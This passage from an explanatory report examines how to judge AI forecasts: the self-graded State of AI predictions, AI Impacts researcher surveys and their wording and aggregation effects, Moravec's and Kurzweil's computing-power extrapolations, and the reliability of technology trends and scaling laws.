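The authors record each forecast as a hit, a partial or a miss, with a one-line reason, and don't edit the original wording. A partial had the right direction but failed a specific condition. Lee reports that, under a further rule in the 2026 edition, all of a forecast's conditions count, not just the easiest.

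The authors graded two of the ten forecasts made in 2025 as hits, five as partial hits and three as misses. Counting each partial hit as half a point, the score is 45%, compared with 57% for all 69 forecasts they have graded since 2018.

One miss was the forecast that a major retailer would report more than 5% of its online sales from AI shopping agents while spending on advertising for such agents reached $5 billion. People did buy things through agents, but the authors found no evidence that either figure had been reached. If the forecast had not included figures, they could easily have called it a hit. Another forecast was that President Trump would ban state AI laws by an order that the Supreme Court would then find unconstitutional. The authors rated it partly correct because he issued an order against state laws, but they found no such ruling.

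One of the hits came from a clause that was easy to satisfy. The authors had predicted that a Chinese laboratory would overtake American ones on "a major leaderboard", and in July 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 took first place in a ranking for web development. They acknowledge that this wasn't an overall lead. Timing affected the grade for their forecast about data centres, which concerned the November 2026 elections. They graded it a partial in October, before the elections took place.

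The authors grade their own predictions, so it matters that outsiders can check the grades. *2025 state of ai report and predictions* called the previous year's grades "tough but fair", but some older ones look generous. In 2021 the authors predicted that a small model would match the best accuracy on the image test ImageNet, 90.88%, with ten times fewer parameters. They counted this as a hit, and their published reason was a Google model that reached 89.53% with about five times fewer. By their own definition, the prediction should have been graded a partial at best.

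None of the forecasts has a probability attached, so we can't tell from the grades whether the 48% rate of full hits came from excellent forecasts of unlikely events or poor forecasts of likely ones.

### Letting a panel decide

Some questions can't be reduced to test scores. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes one about where AI will stand in 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7 and the rise of humans is at level 10. Someone has to judge AI's level because it can't be measured.

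One way to make a prediction checkable is to ask forecasters what a panel will say on a future date, then score them against the panel's answers. This lets organisers reward accuracy on questions that have no measurable answer. LEAP does this for AGI. Its experts' 80% forecast is the chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI has arrived. If AGI arrived but most panelists refused to recognise it, the answer would be no, so the forecast reflects the experts' views about both machines and their fellow panelists.

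Such forecasts are easy to misreport, and the institute did so itself in November 2025. It had described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would then choose each one as the best match for reality. The experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

Critics objected that a share of votes isn't a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that she will win. Suppose one panelist is sure that 23% of the panel will choose rapid progress and 77% will choose moderate progress, so she gives rapid progress no chance of winning the vote. Another thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose rapid progress and a 77% chance that nobody will. His expected share is also 23%, but he gives rapid progress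 a 23% chance of winning. If both answer "23%", nobody can tell from their answers who holds which view.

At first, a researcher at the institute defended reporting the answers as probabilities, as long as the text made clear that they were about the best-matching scenario. By 2 December the institute had corrected the report, which now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

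The correction fixed the reporting, but people still interpret the question's slow scenario very differently. The scenario includes AI that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. One critic thought the scenario was already close to AGI, while some panelists told the institute that it had already come true. If they still disagree this much in 2030, the vote will partly measure how they interpret the text.

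### When a system gets close to the threshold

A definition that seemed clear can become disputed once a system comes close to meeting it. Suppose someone predicts in March that an AI system will score 90% on a certain set of puzzles by the end of the year. In September, the organisers test a new model with two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to the puzzles and manages its memory. The model scores 60% with the standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, and 95% with one that uses memory features designed by the model's developer.

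The developer announces that its model has passed 90%, and the organisers reply that only the 60% score can be compared with other models' scores. Nobody disputes either score, but whether the March prediction is true depends on which harness is used.

The appropriate score depends on the forecast's purpose. The higher one is reasonable for predicting what customers will be able to do, since they can use the model with its memory features, just as people take notes. A shared setup is better for comparing models, because otherwise the score also measures how much effort each company put into its software. A forecaster has to choose which score to use before seeing the results.

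### Moving the goalposts

Enthusiasts complain that sceptics name something only real intelligence could do, then say it never required intelligence once a machine does it. On this view, AGI can never arrive, because people will redefine it each time a machine meets the definition.

The usual view is that the early tests were poor measures of general ability. The Winograd schemas are the clearest example. According to the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1*, their designers wanted questions that a system couldn't answer using statistics from large collections of text, but statistical methods did far better than the designers expected. A high score therefore doesn't show that a system has the understanding the test was supposed to detect. The OECD makes a similar point about speech recognition, where a system can score within a few percentage points of people on a test and still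 fail to understand speech in arbitrary settings.

This answer is right about the Winograd schemas, but a sceptic could use it to dismiss any result. It is more convincing when the sceptic said before the result that passing the test wouldn't be enough. People can also lower the standard, as when someone treats a high score on one set of puzzles as proof of AGI.

Forecasters can improve their definitions and still be held to their old predictions if they score the old wording as it stands and publish the new wording as a separate forecast. The State of AI report predicted in 2023 that some group would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. This hadn't happened a year later, so the report recorded a miss, and it kept the miss when the prediction later came true.

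Marcus has a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage on a list of tasks that could prove him wrong, but he wrote that no system had solved "more than 4 (or maybe any)" of them. That uncertainty about the count suggests that the tasks need stricter criteria too.

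## Judging a survey of AI researchers

Everyone who takes a survey sees the same written question, so a reader can at least find out which event the respondents were predicting. To judge the result, a reader needs to know whom the organisers invited, who answered, what the questions said, how the organisers combined the answers, and whether people's earlier answers proved right.

The table lists the main surveys. Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, ran the oldest, an informal poll he described in *Nature* in 1973. Respondents chose among 5, 10, 20, 50 or more than 50 years, and most split roughly evenly among the last three, which puts the median at about 50 years. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled four groups in 2012 and 2013. AI Impacts ran the other four.

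| Year of answers | Whom the organisers asked | Respondents | Response rate | Target | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | British and American computer scientists | 67 | Not reported | Intelligence at adult human level | About 2022 |
| 2012–13 | People at two sets of conferences, a Greek AI society, 100 highly cited authors | 170 | 31% | Most professions, at least as well as a typical person | 2040 |
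| 2016 | Authors at two machine-learning conferences | 352 | 21% | HLMI | 2061 |
| 2022 | Authors at the same two conferences | 738 | 17% | HLMI | 2060 |
| 2023 | Authors at five conferences and in one journal | 2,778 | 15% | HLMI | 2047 |
| 2024 | Authors at the same six venues | 1,580 | 10% | HLMI | 2042 |

Müller and Bostrom also called their target "high-level machine intelligence", but their version only had to do most jobs as well as a typical person, so their date of 2040 can't be compared with the 2042 from the latest AI Impacts survey. Zhang and colleagues reworded many of the questions in their 2019 survey, as AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) points out, so the table leaves it out.

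AI Impacts published its report on the latest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. AI Impacts describes this round as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but its 2023 round had 2,778 respondents.

### Whom the organisers invited

AI Impacts invites people who have recently published at leading AI venues. This rule stops the organisers from picking researchers whose opinions they like, but it misses people who don't publish. Portfolio reports that the 2024 survey probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which have published less and less at these venues.

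Their absence probably makes the survey's dates later. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that automated AI research would lead to explosive growth. But the sample was small and the disagreement wasn't about HLMI dates, so we can't tell from the interviews how much the missing researchers would have changed the survey's dates.

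Researchers at AI companies aren't necessarily better forecasters. They see unpublished results, but people who expect AGI soon are more likely to join a company that is trying to build it, and researchers at these companies often have money at stake.

A survey's forecast also depends on where its respondents come from. In the 2023 survey, people who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others did. A survey with a larger share of these people would produce an earlier date even if nobody changed their mind.

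Changing who is invited could have the same effect. In 2023, AI Impacts invited researchers from six venues instead of two, and the predicted HLMI date moved by 13 years. Grace and colleagues compared respondents from the original two venues with the whole group and found very similar opinions, so the extra venues don't explain the change.

AI Impacts invites recent authors each time, so the respondents differ from round to round. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same panel repeatedly, which makes it possible to track how individuals change their minds, as Sarma and colleagues note.

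### Who answered

For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts had 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 answers. In 2024 it wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 answers, according to Portfolio. It then removed 23% of the answers because they came from people it had invited by mistake.

A low response rate matters if the people who answer think differently from those who don't. Suppose 15% of the invited researchers answer and, on average, give HLMI a 50% chance by 2047. If the other 85% would have said 30% on average, the average for everyone invited would be 0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × 30% = 33%. A larger sample of the same kind of people wouldn't reveal the problem, because their average would also be 50%.

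In October 2025 Grace published AI Impacts' methodology FAQ to answer the main criticisms of the surveys. She thinks people underestimate how robust the method is, perhaps partly because the group described it too briefly in 2022.

Grace and colleagues argue that non-response did little harm to their 2023 survey. They say its 15% response rate is ordinary for a survey of its size. An older analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, and an expected rate of about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. Their invitations also described the topic only vaguely, so that people with strong views about AI would have no special reason to take part.

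In a trial, AI Impacts offered about 1,000 researchers $50 each and another 1,000 nothing. The group offered money responded at a much higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone. Payment attracts some researchers who don't care about the topic, which should make the sample more representative. Most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, and AI Impacts found no bias that would change the results much.

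This is good evidence against a large bias. But a sample can be biased even when the response rate is normal, and two groups can respond at the same rate even if the sceptics in both don't respond. AI Impacts could test for this by paying a few hundred randomly chosen non-respondents enough that nearly all of them answer.

A small number of answers to a question is less worrying if the organisers chose at random who would see it. In 2022, only 149 people answered the general question about the chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, compared with 1,321 in 2023. The median answer was 5% both times, and the mean rose only from 15.7% to 16.2%.

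### What the questions said

The 2023 survey's dates for HLMI (2047) and full automation of labour (FAOL, 2116) were 69 years apart. This was not a fluke, because the gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

Some respondents may have mistaken feasibility for adoption, as described earlier. Grace and colleagues suggest other possible causes:

- The HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The FAOL question didn't.
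- Before the FAOL question, people had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name an occupation that would be among the last to go.
- Some people may have thought of physical work only when the question was about occupations.

The questions about particular jobs are a plausible cause, since someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate may expect full automation to come later. For that job, respondents most often named one in computing or mathematics, which is close to their own work. AI Impacts could test this explanation by asking some people about FAOL without first asking about particular jobs.

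The blogger thezvi was less charitable in *AI Impacts Survey*. He doubted that respondents really expected machines to outdo people at everything, including AI research, while the world carried on as normal for two more generations, and he concluded that they hadn't thought very hard about the question. This may be true of many of them, but the two dates come largely from different people, so perhaps no one gave both.

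AI Impacts also asks for forecasts in two formats. It gives half of the respondents the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90%, and they fill in the number of years. It gives the other half periods of time, which are 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI, and they fill in the probabilities. The format shouldn't matter to someone with a settled forecast, since the answers in both formats are points on the same probability curve.

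The question format makes a large difference to the forecast. In 2023, people who filled in years reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years, in 2040, while people who filled in probabilities reached it after 34 years, in 2057. AI Impacts assigned the formats at random, so a difference this large almost certainly comes from the format rather than from differences between the two groups. AI Impacts doesn't know which format is more accurate and gives them equal weight, so the famous date of 2047 combines two quite different answers.

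The answers about extinction were inconsistent. One group of respondents estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Their mean answer was 16.2% and their median was 5%. Another group estimated the chance that this would happen because people were unable to control advanced AI. Their mean was 19.4% and their median was 10%, even though the second event is one way for the first to happen and so can't be more likely. The narrower event also got the higher figures in 2022.

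The way a question is asked probably affects other people's answers too, not just those of researchers. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the size of existential risks from AI. When the organisers changed the format and gave examples of very unlikely events, the estimates differed by a factor of almost a million.

These results suggest that most respondents have no date in mind before they open the survey, and work one out from whatever the question makes them think of. This leaves a couple of decades of uncertainty about when researchers expect HLMI, in addition to the uncertainty about whether they are right.

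Changes between rounds are more informative than the dates themselves because the questions have hardly changed, as AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) confirms. A question format that makes people give later dates should do so in every round. Researchers had become more willing to give early dates by 2023, when even the format with the later dates produced a shorter wait for HLMI (34 years) than the two formats combined had produced in 2022 (37 years).

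The reason for the change is less clear. The two surveys shared 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry. On average, the dates for these moved only one year earlier, and 11 moved later. Respondents had brought "every task" forward by 13 years without changing their minds much about particular tasks. Excitement about chatbots may be part of the reason, or ChatGPT may have persuaded them that AI would generalise more easily. The respondents in 2024 placed HLMI 18 years away, which fits an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away. Sarma and colleagues leave open whether the earlier dates reflect that habit or real progress.

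The Delphi method is one way to get more considered answers. Participants see one another's anonymous answers and revise their own over several rounds. Sarma and colleagues cite a review of 13 such studies on the future of AI, though many were about particular fields, such as health care. Delphi studies also take a long time, and participants drop out.

### How the organisers combined the answers

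Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts fits a gamma curve, which starts at 0% and rises towards 100%, to each person's three points. The curve gives the probability that the event will have happened by any given year. AI Impacts then averages everyone's probabilities for each year. The median date is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

Suppose three respondents, Ana, Ben and Chloe, give answers that fit the simplest kind of gamma curve. For each of them, the probability that HLMI has arrived within *t* years is 1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the person's own median.

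| | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | Chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 15 | 50 | 75% |
| Ben | 3 | 20 | 66 | 65% |
| Chloe | 30 | 200 | 664 | 10% |
| Average of the three curves | 4 | 30 | 347 | 50% |

The group's median is 30 years. If AI Impacts had instead taken the middle of the three people's own medians, it would have got Ben's 20 years. Averaging the three medians would give 78 years, because Chloe's 200 is so large.

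Averaging the curves limits how much one extreme answer can affect the group's median. If Chloe had answered "never", her probability would have been 0% for every year, and the group's median would have risen only from 30 to 35 years. AI Impacts treats "never" as 100 million years and found that the choice of such a large number made no difference. An extreme answer has more effect on the later part of the curve. In the example, the group's 90% date depends almost entirely on Chloe's answer, because Ana and Ben are almost certain that HLMI will have arrived long before then.

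The averaged curve can also give the earlier date. If Ben's median were 100 years, the middle of the three medians would also be 100, but the averaged curve would reach 50% after 63 years because Ana's forecast raises the average.

The 2016 survey shows a similar difference in real data. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a median answer of 100 years for a 50% chance of FAOL, while the combined forecast was about 120 years. The averaging method may not explain the whole difference, because the combined forecast also includes people who gave probabilities rather than years.

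In *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (December 2024), Ben Weinstein-Raun, a co-author of the 2023 survey, announced Tom Adamczewski's new analysis of its data. Adamczewski (2024) argues in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgment. He also published his code, so anyone can check how other choices change the dates.

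The shape of the curve matters. Suppose someone gives HLMI a 5% chance within 10 years, 10% within 20 and 20% within 40. She hasn't said when the chance reaches 50%, so her median comes entirely from the curve. The method of combining forecasts matters too. In the example, taking the middle probability for each year instead of the average would have given Ben's 20 years.

Survey data also needs cleaning. In 2023, 196 people gave probabilities that fell over time, which is impossible because an event can't become less likely to have happened as years pass. Others typed a calendar year, such as 2033, when the question asked for a number of years. AI Impacts removed the impossible answers and converted the calendar years. After the 2022 survey, small changes to the code and the cleaning moved the published HLMI date from 2059 to 2060, a shift far smaller than the effects of question wording.

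A wide averaged forecast can hide disagreement. Ana and Chloe hold different views, and the averaged curve describes neither. Respondents may not realise how much they disagree. Individual forecasts varied widely, yet only 10% of those asked thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI.

Surveying thousands of people doesn't reduce this disagreement. The margin of error around the combined forecast was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 only because more people answered. That margin shows how precisely AI Impacts measured the average opinion of people like its respondents, not how accurate that opinion is.

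### Whether earlier answers proved right

None of the median dates for HLMI has arrived yet, but some of the dates for narrower tasks have. AI Impacts has no panel that decides when a task is done, so other people have to judge. It kept all the 2016 tasks in the 2023 survey, whether or not the organisers thought AI could already do them.

Sometimes the company that built the system judges its performance. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that its model GPT-4 had earned the top mark on the Advanced Placement US history exam, a test for American school pupils that includes essays. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120, compared with a best human score of 90, on the 2024 Putnam, a very difficult mathematics contest for North American undergraduates.

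The table compares five of the forecasts with what happened.

| Task | Survey | Median date | Outcome | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a school history essay that gets a high grade | 2016 | 2026 | Earlier, by 2023 | OpenAI |
| Do as well as the best entrants in the Putnam | 2016 | About 2050 | Earlier, by 2025 | DeepSeek |
| Write simple Python code | 2022 | About 2027 | Earlier, by 2024 | 80,000 Hours |
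| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2016 | About 2022 | Later, still expected in 2023 | The respondents in 2023 |
| Prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | 2023 | 2045 | Disputed in 2026 | A forecaster at Planned Obsolescence |

The milestones that came earlier than forecast all involve text, code or mathematics, while the late one requires a robot. The Putnam forecast was off by about 25 years, and the mathematics journal forecast may be off by almost as much.

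These five tasks are too few to measure the researchers' calibration, and they aren't a random selection, because companies announce impressive results but tasks that remain undone go unannounced. Even the successes can be disputed. The essay in the survey also had to get past plagiarism detectors, and DeepSeek tested its model on an exam that had been public for almost a year.

The survey's definition of "feasible" makes it easier to show that a forecast was too late than that it was too early. A task is feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year, if it chose to. A demonstration proves that a task is feasible, but the lack of one may only mean that no laboratory has tried. Someone who counts only clear cases will therefore find more forecasts that were too late than too early, even if the researchers made both errors equally often.

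HLMI requires machines to do every task, so its date depends on the slowest one. The table therefore doesn't show that HLMI will also come sooner than researchers expect. If researchers are too cautious about mathematics and too hopeful about robots, their HLMI date could be too early. The 2023 respondents thought it would take 17 years for machines to have a 50% chance of being able to physically wire a new house. An error about that kind of task matters more for HLMI than an error about essays.

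Grace and colleagues accept that being good at building AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting it, and that experts have often forecast badly in their own fields. They still think AI researchers are among the best people to ask, because researchers know the technology and have watched it progress.

They also point out that the average of many poor guesses can be quite accurate. This works only when some people guess too high and others too low, so that their errors cancel. The wording effects show that respondents are likely to err in the same direction. Changing the format of the HLMI question moved a whole group's median by 17 years, so at least one of the two groups must have been badly wrong.

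Comparing each person's task forecasts with their HLMI date could show whether the more accurate researchers expect HLMI sooner. But each respondent in 2023 gave dates for only four tasks, too few to separate skill from luck.

### The AAAI survey on current methods

A survey can also ask how AGI might come about. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, did so when it surveyed 475 people for a panel's report on the future of AI research, which it published in March 2025. In that survey, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

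About two-thirds of the respondents worked at universities, so the sample leans towards the group that Field and colleagues found more sceptical of explosive growth. The phrase "current approaches" is also ambiguous, since it could mean making language models larger or everything companies were doing in early 2025, including training models to reason step by step and to use tools. Doubting that larger models will be enough is a much weaker claim than doubting that all of these methods together will be.

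A smaller majority in the Cybernews poll said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, but this doesn't show that opinion has shifted since the earlier survey, because the two surveys had different questions and different respondents.

The word "unlikely" also covers a wide range of probabilities. Suppose a researcher gives a 30% chance that scaling current approaches will produce AGI by 2035, and a 40% chance that a new approach will do so by then if scaling doesn't. Her total probability of AGI by 2035 is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 58%. She would be among the 76% in the AAAI survey even though she thinks AGI will probably arrive by 2035.

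## Judging an extrapolation of computing power

The oldest quantitative argument about machine intelligence uses the growth of computing power, rather than a survey of opinion, to predict when machines will match human abilities. The amount of computing that a dollar buys grows exponentially, and the brain performs some number of operations a second, so in some year an affordable computer will perform as many. The best-known versions are by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who both expected that in the 2020s $1,000 would buy as much computing power as a brain has. The calculation can be wrong about how much computing the brain does, how fast hardware will improve, or whether matching the brain's computing power is enough to match its abilities.

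### Moravec's calculation

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot-vision programs already did a similar job. He estimated that the retina checks a million points for edges and motion ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each check, so matching the retina would take 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he multiplied by 100,000 to get 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain.

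Moravec thought supercomputers would reach this speed within a decade, but that nobody would use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person. He therefore based his forecast on when a $1,000 computer would be fast enough. Computing power had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s. At that pace, home computers would reach 10¹⁴ before 2030.

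He also argued that faster hardware would make machines more capable. From 1960 to 1990, most AI researchers worked on machines that ran about a million instructions a second, and their field made little progress. Chess programmers had access to much faster machines through sponsors, and their programs improved steadily until IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. This is decent evidence that slow hardware had held AI back, though Deep Blue could examine 200 million positions a second, and that kind of search helps more in chess than in most work.

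Moravec's forecasts changed a lot over the years. The table follows his own account, Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*.

| When he made the estimate | Operations a second | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer | Late 1990s |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
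| Late 1990s | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

His estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold, which is fewer than seven doublings. The price he assumed fell by a factor of more than a million, which is over 20 doublings. Most of the delay therefore came from his lower estimate of what people would pay. A hardware forecast is hard to judge without knowing what price the forecaster assumed.

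### Kurzweil's calculation

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, estimated the brain's computing power from the connections between neurons. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, and got 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure. He still reached a similar date because he projected faster growth in computing power.

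Kurzweil had plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. He concluded that the growth rate was itself growing, because better computers help engineers design the next ones and because spending on computing rises too. His formula for the calculations a second that $1,000 buys is:

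*C* = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

For 2000 this gives about 2.5 billion. It reaches the computing power of one brain around 2023, and Kurzweil predicts that by 2049 $1,000 will buy as much as ten billion brains. He also assumed that brain-like calculations would cost at least 100 times less than ordinary ones, which makes his dates about six years earlier.

Kurzweil's estimate for the brain is about 23 doublings above the formula's value for 2000. Computing per dollar would reach that estimate in 2023 if it doubled every year, in 2031 if it doubled every 16 months, and in 2046 if it doubled every two years.

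Kurzweil's later data show that computing power per dollar kept growing exponentially, but the growth did not accelerate as his 2001 formula predicted. He reports in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005, with a doubling time of about 16 months. The formula implies growth of roughly 220,000 times over the same period. The essay *Halfway to the Singularity*, also using Kurzweil's figures, puts the total shortfall in 2023 at about a hundredfold.

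Kurzweil's most famous date is 2045, for the Singularity, a period of technological change so fast and deep that it breaks with all earlier history. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the argument from his 2005 book. Kurzweil expects the world's yearly production of new computing power to equal all human brains combined in the early 2030s and to be a billion times greater by the mid-2040s, when he places the Singularity. AI Impacts finds it unclear why the disruption should come only at a factor of a billion. Kurzweil can't get 2045 from the growth curve alone, because he also has to choose how much computing power counts as a singularity.

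### How much the brain estimate matters

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates how much computing would be enough to do what the brain does, measured in FLOP/s, the number of basic arithmetic operations a second. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts. He found estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed.

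His range comes mainly from estimates of how much computing power it would take to model the brain's mechanisms. He gave less weight to methods like Moravec's, which scale up from one part, because the retina differs from the rest of the brain and nobody is sure how much it would take to reproduce even the retina fully. Some recent models of retinal neurons suggest higher numbers.

The top of Carlsmith's range is 10,000 times the bottom, which is about 13 doublings. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, reaching the top would take about 27 years longer than reaching the bottom. The table shows when $1,000 would buy each amount. It starts from a chip that Carlsmith lists at about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for $10,000 in 2020, or 10¹³ FLOP/s per $1,000.

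| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Doubling every year | Every 16 months | Every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 2020 | 2020 | 2020 |
| 10¹⁴ | 2023 | 2024 | 2027 |
| 10¹⁵ | 2027 | 2029 | 2033 |
| 10¹⁶ | 2030 | 2033 | 2040 |
| 10¹⁷ | 2033 | 2038 | 2047 |

This range covers only one way of setting the target. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to Kurzweil's book, uses 10¹⁶ for a simulation that reproduces what each brain region does, but 10¹⁹ for one that reproduces the details of every neuron and connection. The detailed simulation would require another ten doublings.

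Simulating a brain requires memory as well as speed. Carlsmith reports that one researcher who simulated a brain lacked the roughly 10,000 terabytes needed to store its connections, so his program had to recompute them at every step.

### How reliable technology trends are

Moore's law originally described the number of transistors on a chip, which doubled about every two years. Researchers now use the name for any technology whose cost changes by a constant percentage each year:

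cost after *t* years = starting cost × e^(*μt*)

For transistors, *μ* is about −0.5, so the cost falls by 39% a year. Wright's law ties cost to experience instead of time:

cost = *a* × (total units ever produced)^(−*w*)

Here *a* is the cost of the first unit, and each doubling of total production multiplies the cost by 2^(−*w*). Suppose each doubling cuts the cost by 20% and production doubles every two years. The cost then falls at a constant rate of 20% every two years, as under Moore's law. This helps explain why *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws' forecasts usually err in the same direction and by a similar amount. Their forecasts differ when production growth changes. If chip makers' output grew more slowly, Wright's law would predict slower price falls, but Moore's law wouldn't.

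Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far such forecasts usually miss. The older method draws a straight line through the logarithms of past costs and treats each departure from it as temporary. They treat cost as a random walk with drift. Every year it changes by the usual percentage plus a random shock, and the next year starts from wherever the shock left it. Shocks therefore pile up as the forecast reaches further ahead. The forecaster may also have misjudged the usual percentage, and a longer record makes that mistake smaller. Their formula is:

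expected squared error = (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The forecast looks *τ* years ahead and uses the last *m* yearly changes. The *τ* comes from the shocks and the *τ*²/*m* from misjudging the trend. The error is in the logarithm of the cost, and its unit is the size of a typical yearly shock for that technology. Taking the square root gives these typical errors:

| | Record of 5 yearly changes | Record of 33 yearly changes |
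|---|---|---|
| 5 years ahead | 4.5 shocks | 2.5 shocks |
| 20 years ahead | 14.1 shocks | 5.9 shocks |

A typical yearly shock for transistors is 0.24. With the long record, a forecast 20 years ahead would typically miss by 5.9 × 0.24 = 1.4, so the predicted cost would be about four times too high or too low. At the transistor's rate of progress, that is an error of about three years.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by using data up to a past year to forecast later costs, then comparing the forecasts with the actual costs. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years for 53 technologies. The errors grew with the length of the forecast as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because years of unusually fast or slow progress tended to be followed by similar years. A corrected version of the formula matched the results well, though they had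 chosen the size of the correction to fit those same results. The correction raises the transistor error to about four years.

The test probably makes trend forecasting look slightly more accurate than it is. It started with 66 technologies but excluded 13 that had shown no clear improvement, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known to exclude them. Progress also tended to be slightly slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years. Still, an error of a few years in the hardware trend matters much less than the decades of uncertainty in the brain estimate.

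The trend has also continued despite repeated predictions that it would end. Moravec recalls that in the mid-1970s, experienced engineers wrote many articles explaining why chip features couldn't shrink much below three micrometres. Manufacturers solved the problems, and progress sped up. Kurzweil expected Moore's law for transistors to end by 2019 and some other technology, such as three-dimensional circuits, to replace them, as transistors had replaced vacuum tubes. Four earlier replacements make another one plausible, but they don't show that it will come in time to continue the trend.

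### From computing power to ability

Even a perfect hardware forecast would not be enough to predict what machines will be able to do. Moravec remembers that his adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought the computers of the early 1970s were already powerful enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs. Kurzweil himself calls the hardware "necessary but not sufficient".

The gap is easier to measure in modern AI, because developers create a model's abilities by training it, and training takes far more computing than running the trained model. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition model that needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. A computer that could run a human-level system might therefore be far too slow to train one. The biological-anchors model includes an attempt to estimate the training requirement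 as well.

Scaling laws describe what developers get for their training computation. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a language model's error at guessing the next piece of text falls along a smooth curve as developers add computing power, data and parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this formula:

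error = 1.69 + 406/*N*^0.34 + 411/*D*^0.28

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of pieces of text in the training data. The 1.69 is the error that scaling can't remove, because text is never completely predictable. Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* operations.

For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion pieces of text, the formula gives an error of 1.94. Making both numbers ten times larger takes 100 times the computation and lowers the error to 1.81. The probability that the model typically assigns to the correct next piece of text then rises from about 14% to 16%. Other researchers later refitted the data and got different constants, so these figures are only illustrative.

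Nobody knows what level of error would correspond to being able to do an accountant's job. The improvement from 14% to 16% might be trivial or might include the difference between a muddled argument and a sound one, and the formula can't be used to tell which. The formula also leaves out training after the text-guessing stage, such as rewarding a model for solving problems, which can greatly change what the model does. Scaling laws therefore support the claim that more computing will keep producing better text predictors, but predicting a date for human-level work requires separate evidence about how well the models do that work.

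### How long developers can keep adding computing power

The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. By mid-2025, one of the largest training runs, for xAI's Grok 4, had used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations by Epoch's estimate.

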